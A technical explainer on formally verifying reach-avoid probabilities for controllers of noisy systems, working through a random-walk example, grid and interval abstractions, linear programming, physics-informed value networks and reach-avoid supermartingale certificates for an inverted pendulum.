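# Formal verification of reach-avoid probability for controllers in noisy environments

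## What a reach-avoid probability is and what it takes to prove one

A reach-avoid probability is the chance that a controlled system reaches a target region without first entering an unsafe one. Verifying this probability formally means proving mathematically, rather than by testing, that it is at least some stated number. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner et al., 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to reach its destination without leaving its lane. The subject draws on control theory, which supplies the models of cars, robots and pendulums, and on computer science methods for proving programs correct.

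Noise from sources such as wind, friction and imperfect motors disturbs real systems, and a long enough run of bad disturbances will defeat almost any controller, so almost none can guarantee success on every run. A weaker but more useful guarantee is that the system will succeed with at least a given probability, say 99%, from every permitted start. Such guarantees matter more now that engineers train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a neural network by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. A controller can earn a high average reward and still crash unacceptably often, and nobody can determine the crash rate by inspecting the network's weights.

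### The system and its specification

Time runs in steps. At each step the system has a state x, which is a list of numbers; for a pendulum these are its angle and its angular velocity. The controller, or policy, is a function π that turns the state into an action u = π(x), such as a motor torque. Chance adds a disturbance w, drawn afresh at every step from a fixed distribution. The next state is then

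x' = f(x, u, w),

where the function f holds the physics. Once the policy is fixed, each starting state determines a probability for every set of possible runs.

The specification needs three regions of the state space and one number. Runs begin in the initial set, should enter the target set, and must keep out of the unsafe set. The number is the threshold. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, write the reach-avoid probability from a start x₀ as

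The reach-avoid probability Pr(x₀) is the probability that, starting from the initial state x₀, the system is in the target set at some step t and is not in the unsafe set at any step from 0 to t.

A policy passes if Pr(x₀) is at least the threshold for every x₀ in the initial set, so a single initial state below the threshold makes it fail, however high the average probability over the set is.

In their version of the inverted pendulum, a motor must balance a rod upright on a pivot. Angle and velocity both lie between −0.7 and 0.7, with zero for upright and at rest. Runs start with both values within 0.3 of zero, and the target is the smaller square where both are within 0.2. The unsafe set consists of two strips where the rod leans by more than 0.6 and is not swinging back. Under the definition, a run that starts inside the target succeeds at step 0. What happens after the first arrival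 doesn't matter, so a run still counts as a success if the rod reaches the target and later falls over.

A reach-avoid property requires a system to reach a target while staying out of an unsafe set, so it is stronger than either requirement alone. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reachability, safety and the conjunction of the two. A car that never leaves the garage is safe but doesn't reach its destination. Results about safety alone are therefore of limited use for proving reach-avoid. For example, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the probability that a neural policy ever reaches an unsafe state. An upper bound of 1% would not show whether the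 other 99% of runs reach the target.

### A walk with an exact answer

In small cases one can work out the probability by hand. Take a walker on the positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 who starts at 1. Each step goes down by one with probability 0.8 and up by one with probability 0.2. Position 0 is the target and position 4 is unsafe. (The policy is already built into these odds.)

Let h(i) be the probability of reaching 0 before 4 from position i. Then h(0) = 1 and h(4) = 0, and in between the first step gives

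h(i) = 0.8 h(i−1) + 0.2 h(i+1).

Write the left side as 0.8 h(i) + 0.2 h(i) and rearrange: h(i) − h(i+1) = 4 × (h(i−1) − h(i)). Each drop in h is four times the drop before it. If the first drop, from h(0) to h(1), is a, the four drops are a, 4a, 16a and 64a. Together they must take h from 1 to 0, so 85a = 1 and

h(1) = 1 − 1/85 = 84/85 = 252/255, or about 98.8%.

The same drops give h(2) = 80/85, about 94.1%, and h(3) = 64/85, about 75.3%. So a specification with a 95% threshold holds if the initial set is {1} and fails if it is {1, 2}.

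This argument relies on the walk ending with probability 1. The walker could in principle move between 1 and 3 forever, neither succeeding nor failing. But three down-steps in a row are enough to end the walk from any of those positions, and they have probability 0.512. The probability that the walk is still going after 3k steps is therefore at most 0.488 to the power k, which tends to zero as k grows. In a system with continuous states, such an argument is not automatically available, and a proof has to show both that runs end and that they seldom end in failure.

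The walk also shows the effect of the time horizon. A finite horizon requires the system to reach the target within a given number of steps. The walker succeeds within one step with probability 80%, within three with 92.8%, within five with about 96.9% and within seven with about 98.2%. These probabilities converge to the infinite-horizon figure of 98.8%. A lower bound on the finite-horizon reach-avoid probability is always a valid, if pessimistic, lower bound for the infinite horizon, because a run that succeeds by step seven also counts as a success over the infinite horizon. For pure safety, a lower bound for the infinite horizon holds for every finite one, but a finite-horizon bound doesn't extend to the infinite horizon, because a system that has been safe for a hundred steps can still fail on the next. The infinite horizon sets no deadline, so a run that arrives after a million steps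 counts as much as one that arrives after two.

Žikelić and colleagues chose the infinite horizon partly because of a limitation in the older approach, which approximates the continuous system with a finite model. The approximation error accumulates at every step, so a longer horizon needs a larger model.

### Noise in the state and noise in the sensors

The disturbance w is process noise, which changes the system's actual state. Sensor noise directly affects only the reading that the controller receives. If v is the measurement error, the controller acts on x + v, and the next state is f(x, π(x + v), w).

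The definitions that Badings, Žikelić, Chatterjee and their colleagues use include process noise but not sensor noise. The policy receives the exact state, so a guarantee proved on that basis does not carry over to a controller with a poor sensor. Even a small sensor error can have a large effect, as in the pendulum of Badings and colleagues. Suppose the policy's action changes by 2 for each unit of angle, and the sensor misreads the angle by 0.01. The action is then off by 0.02, which changes the next velocity by 0.16 unless the model's cap on velocity takes effect. This error is eight times the largest disturbance that process noise adds to the velocity (0.02).

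If the sensor error v is independent from step to step and has a known distribution, one can treat the pair (w, v) as a single, larger disturbance and keep the rest of the theory. This does not work for a sensor with a constant bias or a controller that averages its past readings, because the next state then depends on something that x does not contain. The bias or the stored readings have to become part of the state, and every extra state variable increases the computation the proof needs.

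### Verifying a given policy and finding a new one

Badings and colleagues distinguish policy verification, which checks whether a given policy meets the specification on a given system, from policy synthesis, which starts with only the system and produces a policy that meets the specification. Their own program starts from a trained policy but keeps adjusting it while searching for a proof, so by their account it solves the synthesis problem. The final proof applies to the adjusted policy, so it is useful to someone still designing a controller but not to someone who has to certify one already in use. Policy repair lies between the two problems and involves changing a controller that has failed until it can be proved to meet the specification.

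Methods also differ in what a failed proof attempt means. The methods in this area are sound, meaning that anything they claim to prove is true, but few can also prove that a policy falls short of the threshold. The algorithm of Žikelić and colleagues returns "Unknown" when it runs out of time, which can happen even if the policy comfortably exceeds the threshold. The algorithm of Vinzent and colleagues can return "unsafe" as well as "safe", but only works on systems whose state variables are bounded integers and whose actions each have finitely many random outcomes.

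### Why simulation is not a proof

An alternative to proof is to simulate the controller many times and count the successes. If the true failure rate from one initial state is q, then n independent runs from that state all succeed with probability (1 − q)^n. When all n runs do succeed, setting this probability equal to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large n, the bound is close to ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

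A hundred runs without a failure therefore support only an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. The walk fails with probability 3/255, about 1.2%, yet a hundred simulated walks will all succeed about 31% of the time. To support a success probability of 99.9999%, the highest threshold that Badings and colleagues certify, the bound must be one in a million, which takes about three million runs without a failure.

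Those three million runs cover a single initial state, but the pendulum's initial set is a square containing infinitely many. Testing a ten-by-ten grid of initial states would take three hundred million runs and still leave the points between them untested. Sampling initial states at random would only bound the average failure rate over the square, while the specification is about the worst point. Every simulation also has to stop after a finite time, and a run that has neither reached the target nor entered the unsafe set by then is undecided. Finally, a 95% confidence bound can be wrong up to one time in twenty.

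Simulation cannot prove that a controller meets the specification from every initial state, but it can refute a claim quickly and is a good check on a proof. If someone proves a success rate of at least 99% and a large simulation shows 95%, there is a mistake somewhere.

### What a guarantee rests on

A formal proof covers every initial state and every sequence of disturbances, but only within the model, so its value depends on how well the model fits the machine. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that the models used in control are mostly imperfect approximations inferred from observed data. Including random disturbances in the model is one way to account for this imperfection, but their assumed distribution must be accurate.

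In the walk, if the true chance of an up-step is 0.3 instead of 0.2, success from position 1 drops from 98.8% to about 95.3%, and the failure rate roughly quadruples. Independence between steps matters even more. If a single draw fixed the direction for the whole run, as a constant wind might, each step taken on its own would still be an up-step with probability 0.2, but one run in five would go straight to position 4, and success would be 80%. A bound proved for independent noise at every step would then be badly wrong, and no test of single steps would reveal the error. Badings and colleagues list robustness to changes in the dynamics as future work.

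The state also has to stay in the region that the model describes. The paper's definition requires f to map every state, action and disturbance back into a closed and bounded state space. The printed pendulum model does not obviously comply. With the rod upright and at rest and the torque at its maximum, the formula gives a next velocity of 8, which the model caps at 5, still above the state space's limit of 0.7. A sensible policy will not apply full torque to a balanced rod, but someone has to check that or count every exit from the region as a failure. The unsafe set does not cover every exit, since its two strips include only part of the boundary.

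### From finitely many checks to every state

The walk needed three equations for its three positions. A pendulum has a continuum of states, but a computer can examine only finitely many cells or points. This is true whether the proof uses a finite model or a certificate, which is a function on states whose properties imply the bound. Two tools extend the result from these cells or points to all the states around them.

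The first is the Lipschitz constant. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Badings and colleagues measure both changes by summing the absolute differences over all coordinates. Their example is a neural network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. The first neuron computes 4x₁ − x₂ and the second computes x₂ − x₁. Each replaces a negative result with zero, and the network outputs the first neuron's value plus twice the second's. The standard method multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers, here 5 and 2, which gives L = 10.

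Consider the cell in which x₁ runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ from 1.4 to 1.6. The network's output at the centre is 3.5. Every point in the cell is within 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 of the centre, so with L = 10 the output differs from 3.5 by at most 10 × 0.2 = 2. One evaluation therefore shows that the output is between 1.5 and 5.5 everywhere in the cell. This range is crude because the network's steepest slope anywhere is only 4, and using L = 4 would narrow it to between 2.7 and 4.3. Finding the smallest constant exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size, so verifiers use overestimates.

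Interval bound propagation, the second tool, does not use the constant. It passes the whole cell through the network one layer at a time. The first neuron's value lies between 4 × 0.9 − 1.6 = 2.0 and 4 × 1.1 − 1.4 = 3.0, and the second's lies between 1.4 − 1.1 = 0.3 and 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7. The output is then between 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.6 and 3.0 + 1.4 = 4.4. This range is less than half as wide as the one from L = 10, which agrees with the remark of Badings and colleagues that interval bounds are generally the tighter of the two. It is still wider than the true range. Both neurons are active on this cell, so the output is 2x₁ + x₂, which runs only from 3.2 to 3.8. The interval method overestimates the range because it treats the two neurons as independent. It allows both to take their largest values at once, even though the first needs a small x₂ to do so and the second needs a large one.

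The same idea handles averages over the noise, which have no usable formula when the function is a neural network. The verifier divides the range of the noise into cells, multiplies an upper bound on the function in each cell by the cell's probability, and adds up the results. The noise w in these benchmarks lies between −1 and 1, with a triangular density that peaks at zero. For the function w², four equal cells give an upper bound of about 0.44 on the average and eight give about 0.27, while the true value is 1/6. Finer cells tighten the bound but take more computing time. With a hundred cells along each axis of the state space, a pendulum with two state variables needs ten thousand cells and a system with four needs a hundred million.

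## The pendulum on a grid: finite models and dynamic programming

The oldest way to compute a reach-avoid probability is to divide the state space into finitely many cells, treat each cell as a single state, and work backwards from the end of the run to its start. This backward calculation is called dynamic programming. Abate and colleagues applied it to the reachability of noisy systems in 2008, according to *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014). *Motion Planning for Continuous Time Stochastic Processes* (2012) cites a 2010 paper by Summers and Lygeros on the reach-avoid problem itself.

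### The backward recursion

Suppose the system has until step N to reach the target. Let V_k(x) be the probability that it succeeds if it is in state x at step k. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, use this recursion for learned models, but it holds for any system of the kind described above:

- At step N, V_N(x) is 1 if x is in the target and 0 otherwise.
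- At an earlier step k, V_k(x) is 1 if x is in the target and 0 if x is unsafe. Everywhere else, V_k(x) is the average of V_{k+1}(x') over the possible next states x'.

The last function computed, V_0, gives the reach-avoid probability from every initial state at once.

In the walk on positions 0 to 4, position 0 always has value 1 and position 4 always has value 0. The values of the other three positions change as follows.

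| Steps left | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.928 | 0.64 | 0.512 |
| 4 | 0.928 | 0.845 | 0.512 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.845 | 0.676 |

Each entry depends only on the row above it. For example, with three steps left, the walker at position 1 moves down to the target with probability 0.8 or up to position 2 with probability 0.2. The value at position 2 with two steps left is 0.64, so the value at position 1 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.928. The first column rises only at odd numbers of steps because a walker at position 1 needs an odd number of steps to reach 0. It tends to the infinite-horizon value of about 0.988.

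The same recursion can also find a policy. A finite Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. If each step of the recursion computes the average for every action and keeps the largest, the result is the highest reach-avoid probability that any policy can achieve, and the chosen actions form a policy that achieves it.

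### The discretisation error

The walk has only five states, so the recursion is exact. The pendulum has a continuous state space, so we must first approximate it with a finite model. The simplest way is to choose one representative point per grid cell, compute where the system goes from that point, and round the result to the nearest representative point.

Rounding can change the behaviour of the system. Suppose the grid points are 0.003 radians apart and a step lasts 0.1 seconds. A pendulum tipping over at 0.012 radians per second turns by 0.0012 radians in one step, which is less than half the spacing, so rounding puts it back at the angle it started from. The pendulum in the model stays still while the real one leans further. In other places rounding moves the pendulum too far. The computed probability may therefore be too high or too low, and we can't use it to prove anything about the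 real system.

The error also grows with the number of steps. Suppose the finite model gets each one-step average wrong by at most ε. One step before the deadline, the computed value is off by at most ε. A step earlier, it can be off by 2ε, because averaging adds a new error to the one already in the values being averaged. After N steps, the error can reach Nε. If ε is 0.001, a horizon of 20 steps allows an error of 2 percentage points, and a horizon of 1,000 steps allows an error of 100 points, so the bound no longer restricts the true probability.

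This estimate is pessimistic for runs that end early, since errors stop accumulating once a run succeeds or fails. A sharper bound is ε times the average length of a run. The walk from position 1 lasts only about 1.6 steps on average, so its error stays small even over an infinite horizon. The bound can still be large for a pendulum that hovers for a long time before it reaches the target or falls.

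Smaller cells reduce ε, but halving their width on every axis multiplies the number of cells by four for a pendulum with two state variables and by sixteen for a system with four. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) puts the practical limit for grid methods at four or five state variables, unless the system has special structure to exploit.

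### Interval models

A finite model becomes sound if it stores a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. Such a model is called an interval Markov decision process. *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions* (ten Voorde, 2024) gives the rule for choosing the ranges. For two cells q and q', the lower bound must be at most the smallest probability of moving into q' from any point of q, and the upper bound must be at least the largest.

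At each step, the recursion uses the probabilities within these ranges that give the controller the lowest value. The ranges contain the true probabilities for every point in the cell, so the true reach-avoid probability can't be lower than the computed one.

Suppose the walk's down-probability is known only to lie between 0.75 and 0.85. The adversary picks 0.75, which makes a down-step three times as likely as an up-step. The four drops in h are then a, 3a, 9a and 27a. They add up to 1, so a is 1/40 and

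h(1) = 1 − 1/40 = 97.5%.

The most favourable choice, 0.85, gives about 99.5%, so the true figure lies between 97.5% and about 99.5%. The adversary gains nothing by changing its choice during the run, because a down-step helps the walker from every position. The 97.5% bound therefore also holds for a walker whose odds vary with time or depend on earlier steps, as long as the chance of a down-step, given the history so far, stays between 0.75 and 0.85. This allows for mild dependence between disturbances, but not for the constant wind described earlier, which makes the next step certain once the first is known.

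When a cell has more than two successors, the adversary ranks them by value. Suppose three successors have values 1, 0.5 and 0, with probability ranges 0.6–0.8, 0.1–0.3 and 0.05–0.2. The adversary first gives each successor its minimum probability, which uses up 0.75. It then raises the worst successor's probability to its maximum of 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.1 to the middle one. The final probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the average value is 0.7.

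*On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) points out that a lower bound on a reach-avoid probability requires a lower bound on the value function, while a lower bound on safety requires an upper bound on a similar-looking function that tracks failure. A method that can err in either direction provides neither bound, even if its errors are small.

The bounds are sound, but wide ranges make them weak. If the lower end of the walk's range falls from 0.75 to 0.6, the guarantee from position 1 drops from 97.5% to 87.7%, and at 0.5 it is 75%, even though the true walk may be as reliable as before.

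ten Voorde ran into this problem with a pendulum mounted on a moving cart. The system has four state variables, and the grid had 16 × 16 × 10 × 10 = 25,600 cells. Neural networks trained on simulated runs supplied the dynamics, and an algorithm called CROWN put a box around each network's possible outputs from a cell. In the first test, a single controller had to bring the system into a small region within 20 steps, or two seconds, without leaving the permitted range. ten Voorde plotted the results for a slice of slow-moving states. The interval model didn't certify a single cell in the slice at the 95% threshold, although simulations from many of the same cells succeeded every time or nearly so. The boxes fitted the predicted cart position and pendulum angle loosely, and ten Voorde had expected this to push many of the lower bounds to zero or close to it.

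In a second test, the program had to choose among three controllers at each step. Building the interval model took 76.7 minutes and finding the policy took another 12.5. Again the model certified no cell in the slice, but this time the policy itself was bad. It switched erratically between controllers, and its simulated success rate was below 40% throughout the slice. Ten Voorde attributes this to the many settings that have to be chosen well, including cell size, and to the need for tighter boxes. A plausible explanation is that when nearly all the lower bounds are close to zero, maximising them does little to distinguish one action from another.

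### Linear programming for a pendulum and a ship

Linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints, is an alternative to the recursion for solving a finite model. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. In its model, a run that enters the target or the unsafe set stays there forever, so the long-run fraction of time spent in the target, averaged over all runs, equals the probability of reaching it. The unknowns are the long-run fractions for each pair of state and action, and auxiliary quantities that track how runs get from the start to their final states. The constraints connecting these unknowns are linear. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) also presents linear programs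 for stochastic systems, but they are infinite-dimensional, so a computer still needs a finite approximation.

Omidi and colleagues split the specification into an objective and a constraint. They maximise the probability of reaching the target, while requiring the probability of staying out of the unsafe set forever to be at least a given safety level. A run that never enters the unsafe set counts as safe even if it never reaches the target.

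This extra condition changes which policies are best. A stationary policy uses the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, every time it visits a state, while a non-stationary policy may change over time. Omidi and colleagues use an example with three states to prove that the difference between the two can be very large. In the start state, the controller can wait, which changes nothing, or gamble. A gamble leaves it in the start state with probability 0.9. Otherwise the run ends, and for one value of the example's parameter, it ends in the target 80% of the time and in the unsafe set 20% of the time.

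Suppose the safety level is 84%, so that at most 16% of runs may fail. A stationary policy that gambles with any positive probability keeps gambling until the run ends, so it fails 20% of the time. The only stationary policy that meets the safety level is to wait forever, which never reaches the target. A non-stationary policy can choose at random once, at the start, to gamble until the run ends with probability 0.8 or wait forever with probability 0.2. It then fails in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of runs and succeeds in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. If gambles go wrong less often and the safety level rises to match, the gap between the success probabilities of the best stationary and non-stationary policies approaches 100 percentage points.

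The general algorithm builds two stationary policies from the solution of the linear program and makes a single random switch from one to the other. The controller needs one extra bit of memory to record whether it has switched. If the only aim is to maximise the reach-avoid probability, a stationary policy is enough. The safety level applies to the average over a distribution of initial states, which is a weaker requirement than a threshold that every initial state must meet.

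The pendulum experiment has no target and tests only whether the pendulum can stay within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) of upright and below 0.6 radians per second forever. The pendulum is one metre long and weighs one kilogram, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. The motor's torque is at most 3 newton-metres in either direction. The noise added to the angular acceleration is drawn from a truncated normal distribution between −0.75 and 0.75. The grid has 201 × 201 points and 81 torques, or about 3.3 million state-action pairs. For each pair, the program draws 100 disturbances, computes the next states, and rounds them to the grid. The transition probability to a grid point is the fraction of samples that land on it. The computation ran on a workstation with a 32-core processor and 256 gigabytes of memory.

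The result is a map of the best achievable probability of staying within the limits. The probability is 1 in a central region, takes intermediate values in a surrounding band, and is zero outside. The central region can't fill the whole permitted set because, beyond an angle of about 0.23 radians, gravity and the worst disturbance together are stronger than the motor. At 0.3 radians, gravity alone contributes an acceleration of 2.9, which the motor can only just overcome.

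Omidi and colleagues compared this map with an older approximation that uses discounting to give less weight to later failures. With strong discounting, the approximation erred on the unsafe side, labelling some states safe even though every policy in the finite model eventually fails from them with positive probability.

The reach-avoid test uses a ship on a river, a version of Zermelo's navigation problem. The ship must reach a port without hitting an island or the banks while a random wind blows it off course. It may anchor permanently in one patch of shallow water. The grid has only 101 × 51 points, and a laptop was enough for the computation. The best policies had the following outcomes.

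| Safety level required | Reaches port | Anchors for good | Hits island or bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 66.9% | 0% | 33.1% |
| 85% | 40.1% | 44.9% | 15.0% |
| 95% | 8.3% | 86.7% | 5.0% |

At the 65% level the safety condition has no effect, so 66.9% is the highest reach-avoid probability any policy can achieve from this start in the finite model. Policies meet stricter levels mostly by not steering for the port. The switching policy reached the port more often than the stationary policy built from the same solution at all but three of the twelve levels tested. The largest relative gain was 16%, from 13.8% to 16.0%, at a safety level of 93.2%. A better stationary policy might have narrowed the gap.

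Omidi and colleagues state that these guarantees apply to the estimated finite models and do not automatically extend to the continuous systems, including the pendulum, and they leave discretisation error to future work. Part of the gap between the finite models and the continuous systems comes from rounding to the grid. In the ship model, a step under the ship's own power covers 0.1 units, which is also the grid spacing, so rounding can shift each coordinate by up to 0.05 units, half the length of the step.

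The sampling may be a bigger problem. An outcome with a true probability of 1% will be missing from a set of 100 samples about 37% of the time, and the finite model then assigns it probability zero. This is serious for the region where the pendulum supposedly stays up with probability 1, because a 1% risk at every step makes eventual failure almost certain. The optimisation makes this error worse by favouring actions whose samples happened to turn out well. If five similar torques each carry that 1% risk, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them appears to have no risk. An interval model would avoid both errors, but would give the looser bounds that ten Voorde found.

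### Approximating the value function with a neural network

Hoshino and Nakahira avoid the grid by training a neural network to approximate the value function. They work in continuous time with a finite deadline, where the recursion becomes a differential equation. The correct value function satisfies this equation and equals 1 at the target and 0 at the unsafe set. The residual measures how far a network is from satisfying the equation at a given point. A physics-informed network learns by reducing the residual at sampled points, along with its errors at the boundaries.

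A function can have a small average residual and still be far from the true probability. In a longer walk, on positions 0 to 100 with the odds reversed so that an up-step has probability 0.8, the chance of reaching 0 before 100 is about 25% from position 1 and practically zero from position 50. A function that equals 1 everywhere except at position 100, where it is 0, has the right values at both ends and satisfies the one-step equation at 98 of the 99 interior positions. At position 99 it misses by 0.8, so the average residual is only about 0.008. Yet the function gives a success probability of 1 at position 50, where the true value is practically zero.

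Hoshino and Nakahira saw a similar training failure in their first test, a one-dimensional problem with a target, no unsafe set and a known solution. A method that relied on residuals alone failed in six of ten runs, and its residuals were no larger in those runs than in the successful ones. Their own method starts with ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated runs and gradually brings in the equation. It learned a near-optimal policy in all ten runs, with value errors comparable to those of the successful residual-only runs.

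They also prove that the learned value exceeds the best achievable probability by at most a boundary error plus a constant times an error from the residual. This bound also limits how far the learned value can fall below the best probability, but only if the learned policy is optimal. A companion bound works in both directions but compares the learned value with the probability that the learned policy itself achieves. This second bound could in principle certify the policy, but someone would have to prove limits on the average errors over the entire domain, which training measures only at sampled points, and find a number for the constant, which is only proved to exist. The theory also assumes that noise acts directly on every state variable, while in the pendulum of Omidi and colleagues it acts only on the velocity.

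The method can handle systems with too many state variables for a grid, such as its second test, a drifting car with seven state variables plus the time remaining. Hoshino and Nakahira simulated each trained policy and compared its success rate with the network's prediction. The mean squared error was 0.0586, compared with 0.0636 for the better of two versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its square root gives a typical error of about 24 percentage points, so the car could easily succeed only 70% of the time from a state where the network predicts 95%.

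## A pendulum controller certified by a neural network

A certificate is a single function V on the states. If V satisfies a few inequalities, it gives a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability over an infinite horizon. This avoids the accumulating error of a finite model because it doesn't require approximating the probability. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers show that a noise-free system settles down by finding a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that falls at every step. In a noisy system, a gust of wind may briefly raise the energy, so the certificate has to fall only on average.

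Žikelić and colleagues turned this idea into a working method in 2022. They train one neural network as the controller and another as V, and a program then checks that V satisfies the inequalities at every state. They describe this as the first method to give reach-avoid guarantees over an infinite horizon for general Lipschitz continuous systems. Earlier methods were limited to finite horizons, polynomial systems or systems without noise.

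### The four conditions

Their certificate is called a reach-avoid supermartingale, or RASM. For a threshold p below 1, it is a continuous function V that satisfies four conditions:

- Nonnegativity: V(x) ≥ 0 at every state x.
- Initial condition: V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
- Safety condition: V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- Expected decrease condition: there is a number ε > 0 such that, at every state x outside the target with V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the average of V over the possible next states is at most V(x) − ε.

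For a threshold of 95%, the level 1/(1 − p) is 20. V starts at 1 or below and has to reach 20 before a run can fail, although it tends to decrease at each step. For p = 1 the level would be infinite, so a RASM can't prove that success is certain when there is an unsafe set to avoid.

Chatterjee and colleagues compare the RASM with two older certificates. A ranking supermartingale must be nonnegative and fall by ε on average at every state outside the target. It proves that the system reaches the target with probability 1, but does not show whether the system enters unsafe states on the way. A stochastic barrier function has the same two levels as a RASM, 1 and 1/(1 − p), but only has to not increase on average. It proves only safety, and even a system that never moves can have one because V stays constant, which the RASM's required decrease of ε rules out.

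### From the conditions to the probability

The proof tracks V along a run. Let c = 1/(1 − p), and let X_t equal V(x_t) until the run reaches the target or V reaches c. If the run reaches the target first, X drops to 0 and stays there. If V reaches c first, X stays at c. Since V is at least c on the unsafe set, a run can't enter that set before X is fixed at c.

First, X is a supermartingale. Before X freezes, the average of V after the next step is at most V(x_t) − ε. Replacing V with X cannot raise this average, because target states count as 0 and states where V is above c count as c. After X freezes, it doesn't change.

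Next, X freezes with probability 1. Žikelić and colleagues use a classical theorem that every nonnegative supermartingale converges, and then use ε to show that the limit must be 0 or c. A simple count gives the same result. Each step before freezing takes at least ε off the average of X, which starts at V(x₀) and can't go below zero. The average number of steps before freezing is therefore at most V(x₀)/ε. (The paper's appendix prints this bound without dividing by ε, a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

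The last ingredient is the maximal inequality, which bounds the probability that a nonnegative supermartingale ever reaches a level λ by its average starting value divided by λ. An example is a gambler who plays unfavourable games, never goes into debt, and stops on reaching λ dollars. After n rounds, the gambler has on average at most the starting sum. The gambler has at least λ dollars if play has stopped and at least zero otherwise, so this average is at least λ times the probability of having stopped by round n. That probability is therefore at most the starting sum divided by λ. The bound holds for every n, so it also holds for the probability of ever stopping.

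With λ = c and a starting value of at most 1, the probability that X ever reaches c is at most 1/c = 1 − p. Since X always freezes at either 0 or c, it freezes at 0 with probability at least p. In those runs the system reaches the target without first entering the unsafe set.

### Certificates for the walk

In the walk on positions 0 to 4, each step goes down with probability 0.8, and the exact success probability from position 1 is 98.8%. The simplest certificate is V(i) = i, which equals 1 at the initial position and falls by 0.6 on average at every step. It equals 4 at the unsafe position, and setting 1/(1 − p) = 4 gives p = 75%. The proof also bounds the average number of steps by 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, close to the true average of 1.6.

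Strictly, the definition also requires V to fall at position 4, where V equals the level, even though the walk has already ended there. The proof doesn't need this requirement, and Badings and colleagues remove it by applying the decrease condition only where V is strictly below the level.

A steeper function does better. Take V(i) = (3^i − 1)/2.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
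| V | 0 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 40 |
| Average V after one step | – | 0.8 | 3.4 | 11.2 | – |

V falls on average at positions 1, 2 and 3, with a smallest fall of 0.2. V is 40 at position 4, so the certificate proves a probability of at least 1 − 1/40 = 97.5%. The interval model gave the same bound for a walk whose down-probability might be as low as 0.75, because this V is proportional to the exact failure probability of that less reliable walk.

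If positions 1 and 2 are both initial, V must be divided by 4 to stay at or below 1 at both. The level at position 4 then drops to 10 and the bound falls to 90%, while the exact probability from position 2 is 94.1%.

The function (4^i − 1)/3 takes the values 0, 1, 5, 21 and 85. It would give the exact answer for position 1, 84/85, but its average doesn't fall. From position 1, for example, the average after one step is still 0.2 × 5 = 1. Replacing the 4 with 3.9 and the 3 with 2.9 gives a valid certificate for 98.7%, but the fall at position 1 is only 0.02. A tighter bound leaves a smaller fall, which doesn't matter in the walk, where the averages are exact. But a program that checks a continuous system approximately needs a finer grid to detect a smaller fall.

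### The pendulum task

Write θ for the pendulum's angle and v for its angular velocity. A step lasts 0.05 seconds. The constants are 10 for gravity, 0.15 for the mass, 0.5 for the length and 0.1 for friction, and the model limits the action u to the range from −1 to 1. With these numbers filled in, the equations are

v' = 0.9v + 0.05 × (15 sin θ + 160u) + 0.02w₁

θ' = θ + 0.05v' + 0.01w₂.

The disturbances w₁ and w₂ have the triangular density between −1 and 1 described earlier. The velocity noise scale of 0.02 and the regions come from the version by Badings and colleagues. The state box extends 0.7 from zero in both variables, the initial set lies within 0.3 of zero, and the target lies within 0.2. Two unsafe strips begin at a lean of 0.6.

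The motor is strong enough to make balancing the rod easy. Full torque changes the velocity by 8 in one step, while gravity at an angle of 0.3 changes it by only 0.22. The hard part is proving that a trained network balances the rod.

### Training the controller and the certificate

Žikelić and colleagues first train the controller with ordinary reinforcement learning, because training it and the certificate together from scratch can be unstable. They use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with a reward of 1 for each step in the target and −1 for each step in the unsafe set, and collect 30 simulated runs per iteration. The controller and certificate networks each have two hidden layers of 128 units. The certificate's output passes through ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive, so the certificate is nonnegative by construction.

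A learner-verifier loop then begins. The learner adjusts both networks to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly they violate the conditions at a list of sample states. The loss adds up several terms:

- the largest excess of V over 1 among the initial states on the list;
- the largest shortfall of V below 1/(1 − p) among the unsafe states;
- the average violation of expected decrease, which the learner estimates by drawing several disturbances for each state and averaging V over the resulting next states;
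- a penalty on each network if its Lipschitz constant exceeds a chosen limit;
- an auxiliary term that encourages V to have its lowest point inside the target.

The expected decrease term depends on both networks. If V rises on average at some state, the learner can change V there or change the controller's action. To verify a fixed controller, one freezes its weights and trains only V.

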